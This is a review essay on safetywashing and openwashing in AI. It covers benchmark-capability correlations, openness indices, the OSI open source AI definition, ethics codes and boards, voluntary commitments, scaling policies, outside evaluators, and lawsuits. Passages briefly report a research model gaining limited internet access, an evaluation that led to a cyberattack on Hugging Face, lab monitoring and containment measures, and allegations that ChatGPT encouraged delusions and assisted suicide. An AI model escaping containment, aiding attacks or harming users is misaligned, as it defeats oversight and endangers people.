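A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for patients, whether its maker trained it specially or just made it bigger. Ren and colleagues respond that safety researchers should prioritize problems that larger models won't solve anyway. That advice relies on models continuing to improve as they grow. It also requires evidence that the larger models will be good enough, which a rank correlation cannot provide, because the top-ranked model may still give too many false answers.

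The correlation might also arise because the companies that can afford the most computing power do the most safety training, in which case capable models would score well partly because of real safety work. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the study still found a capabilities correlation of 69.7% for TruthfulQA among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots.

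Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. If a benchmark's creators scored models by tossing coins, the scores would be unrelated to both capability and safety.

Ren and colleagues' argument is weakest on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They class GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as an oversight benchmark and report a capabilities correlation of 77.7%. But GPQA's creators offered it as material for experiments on how people could get reliable answers from such systems. Such experiments would compare people's success under different methods of supervision. A model's unaided score measures scientific knowledge, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising and does not show whether any method of supervision works. They reply that current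 evaluations do not separate oversight from capability, and that much of the research has in practice become a search for better answers to mathematics and quiz questions. The correlation alone cannot establish this criticism, which is about how researchers use the data.

The study also does not show how often companies mislead anyone. A high correlation makes safetywashing possible, and Ren and colleagues suggest it might happen for public relations, to attract grants, or because people habitually treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers. One thought companies often publicise such benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Those working in industry said they relied on internal tests, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot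 show how common either view is, but they suggest that the scores companies advertise may differ from the evidence they use to make decisions.

### Larger tests in 2026

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

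Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly. They caution that the tests are not necessarily bad, since bias may consist of several things that do not rise and fall together. Still, the weak agreement lets a company report whichever bias test ranks its model highest, much like ethics shopping. Test format also matters, as a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

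Correlations from a few models can be badly misleading, as Wang, Han and colleagues found with their own early results in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). They studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and decide whether it was safe. In another, AgentHarm, models are asked to carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

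With 26 independent models, chance would typically produce correlations of around 20% in either direction. Models from the same family are not independent, so chance correlations could be larger. The 2024 figure of 82.2% for ETHICS is still far beyond that range. The −28.4% for GCG is hard to distinguish from zero, so it cannot show that more capable models are worse at resisting such attacks.

Wang and colleagues also found that a program could do well on R-Judge by answering "unsafe" every time. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. The program identifies every unsafe record, and its answers are correct 52.7% of the time because that is the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 of 0.690 beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could to some extent tell safe records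 from unsafe ones. AgentHarm has a different weakness. It counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, so a model can gain points by being less capable.

Some safety tests have become too easy to distinguish between models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*", examined HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests with a public leaderboard. Average pass rates on three of its datasets of harmful requests were 92% to 94%, so almost any company could advertise an impressive result. A fourth dataset, HarmBench, still separated the models, but its single score combined several behaviours, including refusing dangerous requests and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

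A model that refuses more requests than its rivals may not cause less harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. To show what pass rates can leave out, they multiplied the share of each type of request that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by how common that type is in real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests are also nearly three times as common, so by this estimate the model would answer them about six times as often as requests about self-harm.

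### Openwashing

People can check the label "open source" one part at a time. In traditional software, programmers can study and change a program if they have its source code. An AI model also depends on its training data and its weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that publishes only the weights lets others run and adapt the model, but they cannot rebuild it or see what data it learned from. Even so, people often treat open weights as open source, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

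In July 2023 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse launched Opening Up ChatGPT, an openness index that soon covered more than 50 models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe how it grew into the European Open Source AI Index, hosted at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The index has 14 criteria:

| Type | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Materials | Training data and weights, each for both the base model and the version people use; training code |
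| Documentation | Code, hardware, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card, datasheet |
| Access | Packaged release, unrestricted programming interface, approved open source licences |

In the version of 23 July 2025, which predates the newest models, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo ranked first among popular text models. DeepSeek V3 was about a quarter of the way down, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were near the middle, Meta's Llama 4 was somewhat lower, and Llama 2 was close to the bottom. Tülu, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1, ranked far above Llama 3.1. The overall order depends on how the criteria are weighted, but a reader who cares only about training data can look at those entries alone.

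In 2025 the privacy company Proton advertised its chatbot Lumo as having "fully open source" code and said that it used open source language models. Dingemanse (2025) objected that readers had to guess which models these were. An app's published code does not show how another developer trained the model it uses.

Checking a model part by part does not settle how many parts must be available for it to be called open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, approved a definition for AI in October 2024. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* lists what a developer must provide: the weights, the code for building and training the system, the code for creating the dataset, and the training data. If the developer cannot distribute the data, detailed information about it is enough.

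Critics object most to that exception. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which promotes free software, argues that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training data. The group says the Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejected a stricter rule because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. The OSI's *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* described training data as a benefit rather than a requirement. A year after the definition appeared, FOSS Force (2025) reported that the critics Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens remained unconvinced. Others in the open source community doubted that the term could apply to AI at all.

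*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) points out that this disagreement makes some accusations of openwashing hard to settle. Some developers publish their weights under licences that forbid certain harmful uses, possibly for safety. Calling such a model open source is misleading, because the traditional definition allows no restrictions on use, but its developer may be acting more responsibly than one who publishes everything without conditions.

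The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to want the open source label. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to supply information to businesses that build on their models. Models under a free and open source licence are exempt from these two duties, which *MusGO* (2025) identifies as Article 53(1)(a) and (b). To qualify, a provider must publish the weights but not the training data. It can therefore avoid documentation that a closed competitor has to produce, even if outsiders know little about how it trained the model. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) explains that providers still have some transparency duties, including giving a general account of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, so the makers of the most powerful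 models have less to gain from it.

Many developers now use the narrower term "open weight". OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, says that the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition did not gain support and that measuring each component separately is probably better. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* proposed another framework in August 2026. The digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness on 29 May 2026, according to the forum post *Open source in the AI age*. By November the OSI had begun a series of meetings on the future of its definition, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

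## Whether principles, ethics boards and safety commitments change conduct

To find out whether a code of ethics or a safety commitment changes conduct, researchers have to compare how people act with and without it.

### A code of ethics put to programmers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants were asked to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the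 full text.

Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in the same 11 situations. In one, they could download data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals with the code chose to take the data home, as did six of the 56 without it. Another involved writing software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, and 21 professionals in each group were willing. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those with and without the code in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals.

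The null result is weaker evidence against codes of ethics than it sounds. If opinion is evenly divided, groups of 49 and 56 must differ by about 19 percentage points on a question to reach statistical significance, so the experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one answer in ten. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants also only reported their intentions on a questionnaire, with no risk of losing a job or being reprimanded.

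Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results. Several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others, including the study of business students that McNamara and colleagues adapted, found no effect. Given these results, a company's code is not evidence of its conduct, and the experiment by McNamara and colleagues does not prove that codes are useless.

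Knowing about a scandal may matter more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them would write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

### What gives an ethics body power

Companies also appoint people to raise objections. How much these people can achieve depends on who appoints and dismisses them, what they are allowed to see, whether they can stop a product, and whether they can publish their findings.

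Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had little power. Google announced it on 26 March 2019, chose its eight outside members and gave them no veto. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, so nobody can tell whether it would have taken the council's advice. Google told the news site Vox that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

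An internal team can see much more than an outside council, but it depends on the company for its budget. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work across its research groups. Outsiders would need figures on staff and computing power before and after the change to check this.

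OpenAI later gave another body more formal authority. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, reported that the company's Safety and Security Committee would become a board committee with the power to delay model launches. Its members are OpenAI directors, so they may be independent of management but not of the company. The number of launches such a committee delays is a poor measure of its influence. If it never delays one, it may have little influence, or managers may be fixing problems early because they know it could delay a launch.

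### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included looking for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

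| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, partly because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero there. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual results it reports only fit the lower figure.)

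A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

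The companies' disclosures resemble the selective reporting that economists describe in greenwashing. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not meet the indicator for reporting its models' limitations.

The scores cannot show whether signing changed anything. The companies that signed first scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that their practices were already closer to the commitments. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the companies. The researchers recommend that future signatories report within six months what they have done and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

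### Scaling policies and who may rewrite them

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made more specific promises in published scaling policies. In these, a lab sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help, and tests its models for signs of it. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying the model further. The lab's own leaders usually decide whether the evidence is good enough, and they can amend the policy.

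Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

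Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the policy's new reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". A pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders judging that two conditions hold at once, which Time magazine described as Anthropic being ahead in the AI race and the risk of catastrophe being significant. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, explaining the change to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

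The argument about competitors is serious, since a lab that stops alone may lose influence without making anyone safer. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and amends it often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

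The new policy also provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text in response. Anthropic gave up a firm promise about what it would do, but made its reasoning easier to challenge.

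OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 the company paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* is more tentative than Fortune about what triggered the pause, citing preliminary evidence that a model called Astra "may meet" the threshold.

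This is the best example of a written threshold changing conduct, but the threshold was not the only pressure on OpenAI. An evaluation of the company's models had recently led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, though the attack had made them more urgent. On the day it announced the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

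### Resignations, pauses and resident evaluators

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81". On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Someone who gives up a job at a leading lab is probably sincere, but a resignation does not let outsiders check what the lab did. If many safety-minded employees followed Bengio's advice, the labs would lose the people most likely to notice a broken promise.

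The labs had begun to accept delays and use more computing power for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The monitoring OpenAI announced in August needs about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

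Unlike publishing a principle, a pause delays products. But OpenAI's pause followed a containment failure, and the company decided both when to stop and when to resume. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before the pause ended, argues that labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing the riskiest training. It calls full safety cases, the structured risk arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration for now.

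Anthropic's most demanding step was to admit outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company gave a six-person team from METR laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

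METR's earlier work on Anthropic's August risk report suggests what access to private information can add. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers with only the public version could not have seen how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

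Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has under the terms for the resident team. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

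Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

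The bank comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Still, METR has twice published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which an evaluator working only for show would not do. The independence of another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is more questionable. Anthropic thinks that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, but Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators may see.

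### Promises that authorities can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier lab.

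Under SB 53, a court can test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause commitment under this law too, as long as it published its reasons.

Labs can also choose which promises to put in the document the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the California law and the EU's code. It kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The risk assessments in the governance framework apply to OpenAI's released models and only in some cases to those it uses internally. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to enforce the governance framework than the stricter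 promises outside it.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), write a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act duties behind the code apply whether or not a company signs. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it does not have to rely on what a company chooses to publish.

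The US state lawsuits against OpenAI are closest to an ordinary greenwashing case. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. As Tech Policy Press reported in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

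A court can decide such a claim without a general measure of AI safety by comparing what OpenAI told its customers with what the product did and what the company knew. The states can also demand internal documents that no outside evaluator has published. The suits will not determine whether OpenAI manages catastrophic risks well, and their claims are still allegations.
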